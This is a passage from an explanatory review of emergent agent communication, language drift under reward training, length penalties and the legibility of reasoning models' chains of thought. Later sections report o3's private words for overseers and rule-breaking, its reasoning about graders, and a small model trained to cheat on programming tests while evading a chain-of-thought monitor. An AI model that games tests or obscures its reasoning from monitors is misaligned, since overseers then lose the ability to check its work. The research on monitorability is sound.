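Here π(m) is the probability that the agent now gives to a message m, and π_ref(m) is the probability under the original copy, the reference model. The second average is over the messages that the agent writes, which makes it the KL divergence between the agent and the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If R(m) is the reward for message m, the best possible agent gives each message a probability proportional to

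π_ref(m) × e^(R(m)/β).

This formula shows how the penalty preserves English. Suppose the reference model assigns an English message 10,000 times the probability of a garbled one. The optimal agent will favour the garbled message only if its expected reward is higher by more than β × ln(10,000), or about 9.2β. With β = 0.1, the difference must exceed 0.92. In a game where success is scored +1 and failure −1, the garbled message would have to succeed about 46 percentage points more often. If the two messages work equally well, the English one remains 10,000 times as likely. Without the penalty, the agent would favour the garbled message for any advantage, however small, and would have no reason to favour English if the two worked equally well.

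In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues further trained a captioning model for reward. Without the penalty, it succeeded 82% of the time with the listener it had trained with and 62% with people. With the penalty, the figures were 79% and 69%, and the camping sentence became "mike is sitting on the tent". The original captioning model, which had never trained on the game, had reached 78% with people, so the penalty only partly prevented the decline. People picked the right picture 86% of the time when the researchers instead froze the captioning model and trained a second component to choose among 20 of its drafts.

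The penalty depends on how likely a message is, so it does little to prevent pragmatic drift. For example, the agents can give "Mike has a hat" a private meaning, and it will still be an ordinary sentence.

### Relearning the language from a teacher

Lu and colleagues used a different remedy, seeded iterated learning, which repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
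2. Train the teacher for a short time on task reward.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many examples of the task.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, then start again.

The limited imitation is meant to filter out oddities in the teacher's language, because a student with little time to learn should pick up the regular parts more readily. In most rounds, the student's English after imitation was more probable than its teacher's.

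In a version of the translation game, ordinary reward training raised the German score by 11.32 BLEU and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its original level. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and returned to ordinary reward training, the German score kept improving but the English score began to fall sharply, which suggests that the procedure had held back the drift without removing its cause.

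They also tested a mixture of reward training and imitation of human text, similar to the precaution in the negotiation experiment. Giving more weight to the human text stopped the drift but lowered the German score. At the highest weight, the score was 3.6 BLEU below that of seeded iterated learning. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), reports that the mixture can also collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning makes the agent worse at predicting human text. Lu, Singhal and colleagues combined the two methods in that paper to reduce both problems.

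Whether preserving English reduces performance, then, depends on the method. Sullivan and Koller prove a more general result, that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. But their measure counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time and a model's chance of making the same mistake shrinks towards zero, the measured drift grows without limit, even if every sentence the model writes is clear. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that better performance requires less readable text. Sullivan and Koller argue that if readable reasoning leads people to the wrong answer but the model to the right one, the model has changed what the reasoning means. That may happen on some problems that people can't solve, but a model could also learn to write a correct argument in plain English.

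### Newer language models

Most of these experiments used small networks from before the era of chatbots. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built from a pretrained language model in Among Us, a game in which one player is secretly an imposter and the others, the crewmates, talk before voting on whom to eject. The researchers rewarded a message when it made the other crewmates more confident about who the imposter really was. The agents learned to back their accusations with evidence, and the crewmates won twice as often as they did with standard reinforcement learning.

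The training included a constraint that favoured natural language. When its weight was too low, all the models trained by reinforcement learning stopped using natural language within a few iterations and produced random tokens. Some crewmates learned to say nothing. Starting from a much better model evidently wasn't enough to keep them writing English.

Agents may develop private usage even without a partner. Sullivan and Koller trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on school maths, repeating the training several times from the same starting point. In two of the three model families, models from separate runs were worse at following one another's reasoning when trained for correct answers than when trained to imitate worked solutions. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction, as one would expect if the reward did not constrain the wording.

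### Did the agents save anything?

In Lee and colleagues' translation game, drifted messages became excessively long, whereas pressure for efficiency might have made them shorter. The first agent had no incentive to end a sentence and tended to repeat the same token, so the researchers had to cap each message at the length of the French original. Lu and colleagues found that a similar cap slowed the drift, reducing the loss in English from 10.2 to 6.0 BLEU. Even with the cap, Lee and colleagues' drifted captions were repetitive, with only 65% of the words in a message distinct, compared with 87% before the game.

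Some changes look like compression. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier guessing game in which "is it a cat?" became "is cat?". In the translation game, the drifted agent produced "to" in only 22% of the places where the human English had it, compared with 62% for the agent with both added rewards. "Punk" could mean either a baby or a child, which removed a distinction. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) interprets joint training as compressing communication by discarding distinctions the task doesn't need. But an agent can lose a word because it no longer affects the reward, even if leaving it out brings no benefit. The translation agents didn't shorten their messages, and one filled the space by repeating a word, as in "table table table".

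The reward did give the agents some reason to develop private conventions. When both agents learned, the German score reached 24.51, about two points higher than when only the second agent learned. But the agents were rewarded for succeeding at the task and gained nothing by using less time or computation. They also had no channel designed only for machines, and still sent words from an ordinary vocabulary. They drifted from English because the training rewarded the result and, unless the researchers added a remedy, did little or nothing to preserve the language. None of these experiments penalized the agents for each word, so they cannot show what such a penalty would have done.

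## Do agents invent shorter codes when messages cost something?

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of charging for words in signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The agents start with no language at all, so any code they end up with comes from the training. A typical round has four steps:

1. The speaker sees an object.
2. It sends a string of symbols, which have no meaning at first, and closes the string with an end marker.
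3. The listener reads the string and says which object it thinks the speaker saw.
4. If the listener is right, both agents earn a reward.

At first, both agents guess, but training reinforces the guesses that succeed, and after many rounds the pair may settle on a code.

Suppose there are four objects, and in 100 rounds the speaker sees a cup 48 times, a plate 24 times, a lamp 16 times and a kite 12 times. The speaker has two symbols, a and b. Each message ends with a marker, shown here as a full stop, which counts towards the message's length.

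| Object | Rounds in 100 | Efficient code | Reversed code | Padded code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 48 | . | aa. | aaaa. |
| Plate | 24 | a. | a. | aaab. |
| Lamp | 16 | b. | b. | aabb. |
| Kite | 12 | aa. | . | abbb. |
| Average length | | 1.64 | 2.36 | 5 |

The efficient code averages (48 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 16 × 2 + 12 × 3) / 100 = 1.64 symbols per message, because the most common object has the shortest message. Human languages follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law of abbreviation. But the agents win every round with any of the three codes, so a reward for success alone gives them no reason to prefer the efficient one.

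### Long messages when length is free

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, ran this game with 1,000 objects. The most common object came up in 13% of rounds, and the rarest came up a thousand times less often. Both agents were small recurrent networks, which handle a message one symbol at a time. In the version closest to human writing, each message could contain up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40.

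The agents that learned to communicate used messages averaging 29.40 symbols, compared with 2.29 for the best possible code and 21.30 for a code that assigned each object a different string of random keystrokes. The agents also tended to give the most common objects the longest messages.

To find the cause, the researchers examined untrained networks. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages. But when untrained listeners read the long messages that trained speakers had produced, the listeners' hidden states for different messages were further apart than when they read English words or the optimal code. Long messages were therefore easier to tell apart, and the speaker was not penalized for sending them. Much of the extra length was the same symbol repeated.

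The researchers then added a charge for length, so that training minimised

listener's error + α × message length.

With the length penalty set at α = 0.5, the average fell to 7.22 symbols and common objects got shorter messages than rare ones. That is still about twice the average length of common English words, which is 3.68 characters when weighted by frequency of use. Training also became slower and failed more often. In a version with 1,000 symbols, α = 1 produced a nearly optimal code, but at higher values the agents never learned to communicate. In these games, the agents used wastefully long messages unless the researchers penalized length.

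### A lazy speaker and an impatient listener

Most of the symbols in those long messages had no effect on the listener's answer. Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, replaced symbols at random, one at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. Only 11% of the symbols mattered, about three in each message, and they were all near the end. Cutting a message short could therefore remove the only symbols the listener used.

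The researchers changed both agents. Their "lazy" speaker paid for length, but the charge depended on how well the pair was doing:

charge per symbol = accuracy⁴⁵ / 10.

The length penalty's weight is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%, so the agents could explore long messages before they had to shorten them. The "impatient" listener guessed after every symbol, and training used the average error over all its guesses, which rewarded the speaker for putting useful information first.

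Impatience and laziness together reduced the average message length from 29.91 symbols to 3.78, close to the 3.55-character average for common words in four human languages. Impatience alone gave messages of about 20 symbols, with shorter ones for common objects. Laziness alone left messages near the maximum length.

That last result seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which penalizing the speaker for length was enough, probably because the two penalties worked differently. Rita and colleagues' penalty almost disappeared when shorter messages reduced accuracy, so the speaker could go back to long ones. The earlier penalty stayed at 0.5, five times the maximum of the newer one. A length penalty may therefore have little effect if it is weak or if the listener needs the whole message before it can respond.

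### Codes with reusable parts

A short code can still be hard for an outsider to learn. The 1,000 objects in these games had no features in common, so the agents could only give each one an arbitrary name. When objects share colours and shapes, agents can develop a compositional code, which is built from reusable parts. For example, a symbol might mean "red" whatever the object. Someone who knows the parts can understand a message about an object they have never seen.

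Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested when this happens in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One agent saw an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, making 64 possible combinations. The other had to identify two of these attributes by asking two one-symbol questions. The agents mastered the training objects in every version of the game, but their results on new objects varied greatly between versions.

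| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer remembers the first round? | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a private code for the whole object. With 12 symbols, one for each possible colour, shape and style, the agents still gave the same symbol different meanings in different rounds. The symbols had stable meanings only in the most restricted version. For a red, filled square, the questioner sent Y to ask about shape and got 2 for "square", then sent X to ask about colour and got 4 for "red". The researchers reduced the vocabulary and removed the memory in the same step, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

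In Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, agents moved around a simulated plane and had to tell one another where to go. They had no tight limit on how many symbols they could use, but each utterance carried a penalty. Rare symbols carried an extra penalty of roughly −ln(p), where p is the symbol's share of all use so far. This extra penalty is 0.69 for a symbol that makes up half of all use and 4.6 for one that makes up a hundredth. Popular symbols therefore carry a smaller penalty, and synonyms tend to die out.

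The agents tried many of the 20 available symbols early in training, then settled on a few, each with its own meaning. Mordatch and Abbeel labelled two of them GOTO and GREEN after watching what the agents did. GOTO usually came first, because the listener could start moving before it knew the destination. If there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it. With a smaller fixed vocabulary, training had got stuck on codes that merged different concepts. The researchers attribute the orderly code to the variety of tasks as well as to the penalties on messages.

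### Matching numerical messages to human phrases

Other researchers let agents send lists of numbers instead of symbols. This makes training easier, because it can use the listener's errors to directly adjust the numbers that the speaker sends. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed the name "neuralese" for such messages. In one of its games, two cars that could not see each other exchanged lists of 64 numbers to cross an intersection without colliding. The agents used numbers because engineers had given them a channel for numbers, not because they had drifted away from words.

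Nobody had a bilingual dictionary for these messages, so the researchers matched them to human phrases by the beliefs they would produce in a listener:

1. They recorded agents playing the game, and people playing it with typed messages.
2. For each numerical message, they estimated how likely each possible situation of the sender was, given the message and what the listener could see.
3. They made the same estimate for each human phrase.
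4. They chose the phrase whose beliefs were closest, on average, to those produced by the numbers.

The method measures closeness with the KL divergence. Suppose a numerical message implies an 80% chance that the other car is entering the intersection and a 20% chance that it has left. If "going in" implies 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.007. If "done" implies 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.36, so the method selects "going in".

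Andreas and colleagues matched messages by the beliefs they produce, because matching them by the actions they cause can mislead the listener. In their example, a listener has to pull the lever that matches a shape's size, and its language has only two words, one for shapes with few sides and one for shapes with many. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the right lever but gives it a false belief about the shape. Matching beliefs avoids this and still limits the loss in performance. For a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that a translation with an average divergence of at most D lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). If D is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

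The method worked much better in some games than in others. In a colour-naming game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated messages than with human descriptions. In the driving game, the simulated listener had to work out which of two situations a message came from. It was right 57% of the time with translated messages, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for human phrases. The agents reached 85% with the original numeric messages, so translation lost most of the useful information. The method can return only phrases that people used in the game, so a message with no human equivalent is translated as the nearest phrase, which may be misleading.

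### Do models that already know English behave the same way?

The agents in these experiments had never learned a human language. Most were also recurrent networks, and Chaabouni and colleagues left open whether transformers would also tend toward long messages. Later work with pretrained models supports some of the findings about length, but gives much less support to what one might infer from them about readability.

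The closest test is Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. They trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to describe four pictures repeatedly to a listener. For each picture, the model drafted several descriptions, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. When the trained model played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter during a game, while people's success rate rose.

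The training objective had to include both success and message length. Messages grew 7% longer during the game when only success counted, and a simulated listener did little better than guess when only length counted. The small networks had shown the same pattern, sending long messages when length was not penalized and failing to communicate when the penalty was too high.

Unlike the small networks, Gemma kept using English that people could follow. It mostly dropped function words such as "the" and reused the nouns that had worked before, much as people do. Listeners also responded faster to it than to the version trained for success alone. But Vaduguru and colleagues trained only the speaker. The listener used in training had already learned from human captions and stayed fixed, like the frozen partner in the Facebook negotiation experiment. If both models were trained with a penalty for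 length, they might develop a code that is much harder for people to follow.

Pretrained models show little sign of shortening their messages when length carries no penalty. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared the wording that partners came to share in repeated picture games. People's shared phrases rarely exceeded 7 tokens, while some of the AI agents' phrases ran to more than 30. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), a language model trained for communicative success copied its input when there was no length limit and wrote in a telegraphic style when there was one.

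Very tight length limits can lead pretrained models to invent words. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to describe flags. When it could use only one word, 46% of its words were new, including "blorple", but it invented none when it could use two. A Qwen model invented none even with one word. When the researchers told GPT-4o to devise a concise language, its partner identified 89% of flags from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary English. Partners who didn't know about the new language did 10 to 15 percentage points worse. So a private code can be more efficient, but GPT-4o devised this one because it was told to.

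The findings on vocabulary and memory did not fully hold for GPT-5.4 mini. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of the model invent a code for eight objects. Agents with a private notebook did best when there were more possible messages than objects, reaching 87% accuracy with 25 possible messages, where guessing would give 25%. With exactly eight messages, coordination was fragile. Kottur and colleagues had obtained a better code by restricting vocabulary and memory, but their networks stored the code in their weights. GPT-5.4 mini's weights did not change, so it had to rely on its notes and a record of recent rounds.

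In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026), a tighter limit also made a code much harder to establish. The agents were two different models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with fixed weights. A separate program rewrote each agent's instructions based on its results. In one game, each object was a string of four letters, and the speaker could send 12 symbols of two kinds, exactly three per letter. The pair developed a letter-by-letter code and identified 91% of new objects. Guessing would give 12.5%, and a listener that only noticed repeated letters could reach 59%.

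In a harder game, objects had three letters with six possible values each. Encoding each letter separately required nine binary symbols, but the agents had only eight. They could have treated the letters as a base-6 number and written it in binary, since there were 6³ = 216 objects and 2⁸ = 256 messages. But the best result was 11%, compared with 5% for guessing. Some runs succeeded after the researchers penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept more successes in the listener's memory and optimised the speaker first. People could still understand the code because the optimised instructions explained it in readable text.

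## Does training for reward or brevity change the written reasoning of language models?

Reasoning models learn to solve hard problems through much the same training that led the negotiating agents to drift away from English. A program checks the answer, and the reward usually doesn't depend on how readable the reasoning is. Some developers also reward short answers, which the negotiation experiments did not do. With or without a reward for brevity, the model still reasons in text, but people may find that text harder to follow.

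### Two languages in one chain of thought

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers. The company placed no other constraint on the reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, a competition maths exam, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

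Pressure for brevity can't explain the mixing, because the reward did not depend on length and R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the original model's training text, which covered several languages, especially English and Chinese. DeepSeek used the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, but at a strength of only 0.001. By roughly the same arithmetic as for the negotiating agents, a text that is 10,000 times less likely than its English equivalent under the reference model would outweigh the added penalty if it raised the expected reward by about 0.01. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so small changes could add up over the 10,400 steps of training.

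For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and then added a further reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

A 200-word chain of thought with 30 words in the wrong language would earn a reward of 170/200 = 0.85. DeepSeek reports that this reward slightly reduced performance. In a test on a smaller, 7-billion-weight model, maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. This might be because mixing languages helped the model reason slightly better, or only because the model now had two goals to balance.

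Reward training can also make a model reason in a single language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) used the same training algorithm in several languages and found that the reasoning reverted to the language that dominated the model's original training text. Performance in less common languages fell sharply.

Language mixing still occurred in 2026. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a coding model released that February, includes results from Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the share in GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, but they were more common when the reasoning degraded into repetitive loops.

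### "Vantage", "disclaim" and "illusions"

Apollo and OpenAI found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, used words such as "vantage", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade" in its reasoning far more often than they appear in ordinary web text, according to the news site The Decoder. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common when o3 worked on science questions as in normal human writing, according to 1a3orn's *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025).

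Some of the words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" were associated with breaking rules. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" changed from one use to the next, and the words appeared in cryptic phrases such as "disclaim illusions". The same word could also be clear in one trace but have no clear meaning in another. In one trace, o3 wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation", which is odd but understandable. In another, it repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times each.

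OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compared versions of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in early versions but became more common in later ones, where they increasingly meant whoever or whatever would grade or oversee the model rather than something in the task. In one test scenario, reasoning about grading and oversight became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so there is little sign that the model adopted such words to save space.

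GPT-5 similarly used "Redwood", the name of a safety organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five tests for deceptive behaviour, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

In a comment on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a 2026 essay by 1a3orn, one of the researchers writes that the long repetitions came almost entirely from the safety training that followed reward training. That stage included training o3 to imitate selected chains of thought. According to the researcher, reward training alone had changed what words meant but had not produced the extreme loops. If this is right, the passages that look most like an alien language are weak evidence of what rewarding correct answers does.

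### Useful shorthand or an accident of training?

One explanation for the odd words is that they help the model reason. A model might use "watchers" in a slightly special sense because it is useful, then do the same with more words until it has a compact private language. 1a3orn also considers several alternatives, including that the words serve no purpose. Training can reinforce a stray word just because it appeared in a successful attempt, as with the negotiating agents. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few games in red socks and keeps wearing them.

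According to a Meta report quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's essay, gibberish usually lowered the reward and declined early in training, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

The strange words might also help the model without meaning anything. A stretch of nonsense could move it away from an unproductive line of thought, or give it more forward passes before it has to answer. Deliberate concealment looks less likely. If o3 were hiding its reasoning, it should use the strange words most when it expects to be checked for bad behaviour, but it used "marinade" somewhat less often in such tests than in the science questions.

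An experiment could help to separate these explanations by stopping the model just before its answer, editing the reasoning in several ways and letting the model continue. This would be better than deleting the words and measuring accuracy, because deletion also removes forward passes and leaves the model with a kind of text it would not have written. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

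| If the odd words are | Delete them | Replace them with as many neutral tokens | Paraphrase them in plain English |
|---|---|---|---|
| shorthand with a meaning | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | little change |
| a useful pause | accuracy falls | little change | little change if the length stays the same |
| a by-product | little change | little change | little change |

Making the same edits to ordinary words would show how much harm comes from the editing itself. If a plain English paraphrase works as well as the shorthand and has the same number of tokens, the shorthand did not save any tokens. A failed paraphrase would be harder to interpret, because its writer may have misunderstood the original. Outsiders can't run this experiment on o3 because OpenAI does not give them the model's raw reasoning.

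*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsense before giving a coherent answer, while Claude models' reasoning was more legible. *R1 CoT Illegibility Revisited* (2026) repeated the test of R1 with the same code and science questions but used a different company to host the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero.

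The more readable copy of R1 was also more accurate, getting 29% of the answers wrong compared with 40% for the original copy. On the questions where the original copy had been least legible, the more readable copy got 48% wrong and the original got 78% wrong. Much of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from a badly configured copy of the model and not from anything R1 had learned. The original author found this convincing and conceded that some of the first paper's conclusions lacked good evidence, but pointed out that illegible reasoning might still be better than none.

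Some commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* argue that the strange language in o3's reasoning is probably a flaw that better training would remove, since no other company's models write anything as strange, even though some are more capable. Others reply that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to look normal, in which case its readability is not evidence of what reward alone would do. Anthropic, for example, has said that it applied reinforcement learning directly to its models' reasoning until Claude 4.5, and that later models still learned from the earlier ones' reasoning.

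This reply is reasonable but hard to test, because most companies don't publish how they train the chain of thought. The sceptics complain that it could be used to explain away any readable model. The observations establish that meanings shifted during o3's training, but not that the new meanings let o3 solve more problems or use fewer tokens.

### What a length penalty rewards

Developers who want shorter reasoning can ask for it directly. A common precaution is to apply the length penalty only to correct answers, so that a model gains nothing from a quick wrong one. A simple version is

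reward = C × (1 − α × L / L_max),

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens used, L_max is the most allowed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.2 and a limit of 10,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.96 if it takes 2,000 tokens and 0.84 if it takes 8,000. A model that is right 90% of the time with 8,000 tokens therefore averages 0.756. If it were right only 80% of the time but used 2,000 tokens, it would average 0.768, so this penalty would favour the shorter and less accurate approach.

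The formula counts only tokens, so it favours cutting any sentence that doesn't help the model reach the answer, even if the sentence would help a reader. It favours replacing a plain word with an obscure one only if the obscure word takes fewer tokens.

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with both a length penalty and a reward for consistent language. When 1a3orn gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model began in nearly complete sentences, but later in the same chain of thought it dropped verbs and spaces and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". These abbreviations have fewer letters but use more tokens, since "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each and "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage of the shorthand took 92 tokens, and 1a3orn rewrote it with full words in 89.

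1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the notes people make when they work quickly. V3.2 also occasionally used Chinese phrases in its English, and in one of them it replaced a character with another that is also pronounced "dào", a mistake people make when typing Chinese by sound. There would be no reason for that mistake to appear in a newly invented code. The token comparison covers only one passage, and leaving out verbs does save tokens, so the penalty may well have encouraged the terse style, but the model still seems to have learned that style from human writing.

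### Replacing sentences with reserved symbols

Engineers can shorten the text much further if they give up words altogether. The reserved symbols that Ramji and colleagues developed at IBM, which they call an abstract chain of thought, number 64, and the model can write at most 128 in a row. It learns to use them in stages:

1. The researchers take a question with a written solution and put a random string of symbols between the solution and the answer.
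2. They train the model to produce the answer from the question and the symbols, while blocking its attention to the written solution.
3. The model writes its own symbols from the question alone, and the researchers train it on those symbols together with the correct answer.
4. They repeat this process twice more, with the model choosing the symbols each time, and then use reinforcement learning to favour symbols that lead to good answers.

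The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The token counts include the final response.

| Method | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Written reasoning, with further training | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Written steps gradually removed in training | 88.6% | 169 |
| Symbols, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Symbols, all stages | 90.8% | 144 |

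Where the symbols reduced token use the most, they lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points compared with written reasoning. A model without symbols, trained to drop its written steps a few at a time, used almost as few tokens and was only about two points less accurate than the model with symbols.

Reinforcement learning alone did not teach the model to use the symbols well. That depended on the earlier stages, in which engineers forced information from written solutions into the symbols.

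On AIME, which is much harder, using symbols cut the token count only 2.7-fold, from 9,343 to 3,438. Accuracy was 25.6% with written reasoning and 24.4% with symbols. The model could write no more than 128 symbols, so over 3,300 of its tokens must have been ordinary text, and it was probably still doing much of its reasoning in words.

Ramji and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one that would settle the argument over o3. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the original model's score, when they shuffled the symbols, and to 84.6% when they cut the string to 32 symbols. The symbols and their order affect the answer, but the test doesn't show what any of them means. Unlike continuous thoughts, the symbols form a short, discrete string, so researchers can at least count, rearrange and compare them.

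### Shorter text and less readable text

A chain of thought can be perfectly clear and still leave out the reasoning that mattered. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured both problems in a model trained for brevity. They applied a length penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and its average reasoning on a set of science questions shrank from 70.8 sentences to 24.1. Another language model then rated the text from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. The researchers combined the two as

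monitorability = √(coverage × legibility).

The model cut two-thirds of its sentences, but its score fell only about 8%, from 3.79 to 3.48. A text with full marks for legibility and 3 for coverage would score √12, or 3.46, so a drop of this size can occur without any loss of legibility. Anwar and colleagues treat the drop mainly as a loss of coverage.

They then tried to recover the missing information without rewarding length. For each question, the model wrote several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. Training rewarded a chain of thought if it made its own answer more likely than the other chains did:

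reward = [ln p(answer after its own reasoning) − ln (average p(answer after each chain))] / length of the answer.

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of three others. The average of the four probabilities is 0.35, so the part in brackets is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning doesn't help predict the answer.

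A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues penalized changes in how the model answers after a given chain of thought. This penalty discourages the model from giving existing text a new meaning, which the usual penalty on unlikely messages did not prevent in the picture game.

The extra training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. The reasoning grew from 24.1 sentences to 34.8, still half its original length. On AIME, which was not used in the training, the method recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. The ratings came from a language model, and a chain of thought that only stated the answer would also earn the training reward. The researchers also looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer.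 The share of chains with at least one such passage fell from 42% to 37% after compression and returned to 42% after the extra training, but the margins of error overlap.

Other evidence links length to monitorability, but not consistently. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer text during training may limit gains in monitorability, even as performance improves. It also found that reinforcement learning for correct answers can itself produce such gains.

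Training can make reasoning less informative even without pressure for brevity. Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pass the programming tests it could see while getting past a monitor that read its chain of thought. The model learned to cheat in 86% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the same restorative training, the model cheated in 27% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating.

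## How does reasoning in continuous vectors work, and what does it save?

Continuous thoughts replace tokens, whereas a model trained for brevity still writes them, even if they are shorthand or reserved symbols. Most work on continuous thoughts builds on Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

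### From one hidden state to the next

Coconut changes only what enters the next pass:

written reasoning: next input = e(token chosen from h)

Coconut: next input = h

Here h is the top-layer hidden state at the latest position, and e(…) is the list of numbers the model looks up for a token. Both have the same length, so h can take the place of the token's list. A marker after the question starts this mode, and a second marker returns the model to ordinary writing. The model can learn when to stop thinking, but Hao and colleagues found that a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

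A pretrained model has never had its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Training begins with written solutions and replaces their steps with thoughts, starting from the first step. For the pencil sum, with one thought per step, the stages would be:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | "7 × 12 = 84", "84 + 29 = 113", answer |
| 1 | one thought, "84 + 29 = 113", answer |
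| 2 | two thoughts, answer |

Training penalizes errors only in the remaining text, so at stage 1 the thought is useful if it helps the model write "84 + 29 = 113", whether or not it resembles the sentence it replaced. In principle, the model could find a better way than words to represent the step.

The model needed to train on reasoning in words first. When the researchers skipped the stages and trained it with continuous thoughts from the beginning, it solved 14.4% of a set of school maths problems, slightly fewer than a model that answered without any reasoning (16.5%).

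The training is also slow. A model can learn from a whole written solution in one parallel pass, but an example with six continuous thoughts takes seven passes in sequence.

### Better at logic, worse at arithmetic

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, using three sets of problems. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA list statements about made-up categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", and ask what follows from them. The researchers designed ProsQA to have many chains of inference that don't lead to the answer. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens and thoughts, including the answer, in brackets.

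| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, but no thoughts | 21.6% (2.3) | 99.9% (3.0) | 95.5% (8.2) |

Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning on ProsQA but almost 9 points lower on GSM8K. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests that the two kinds of task might differ because choosing a token commits the model to one path, which makes exact calculation easier but an early mistake more damaging. On ProsQA, the model that reasoned in words often followed a wrong path and then invented a link to get off it.

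The last row of the table makes the ProsQA result less impressive. In that version, the researchers removed the written steps stage by stage without replacing them, and the model still reached 95.5%. On GSM8K, however, the thoughts added 12.5 points.

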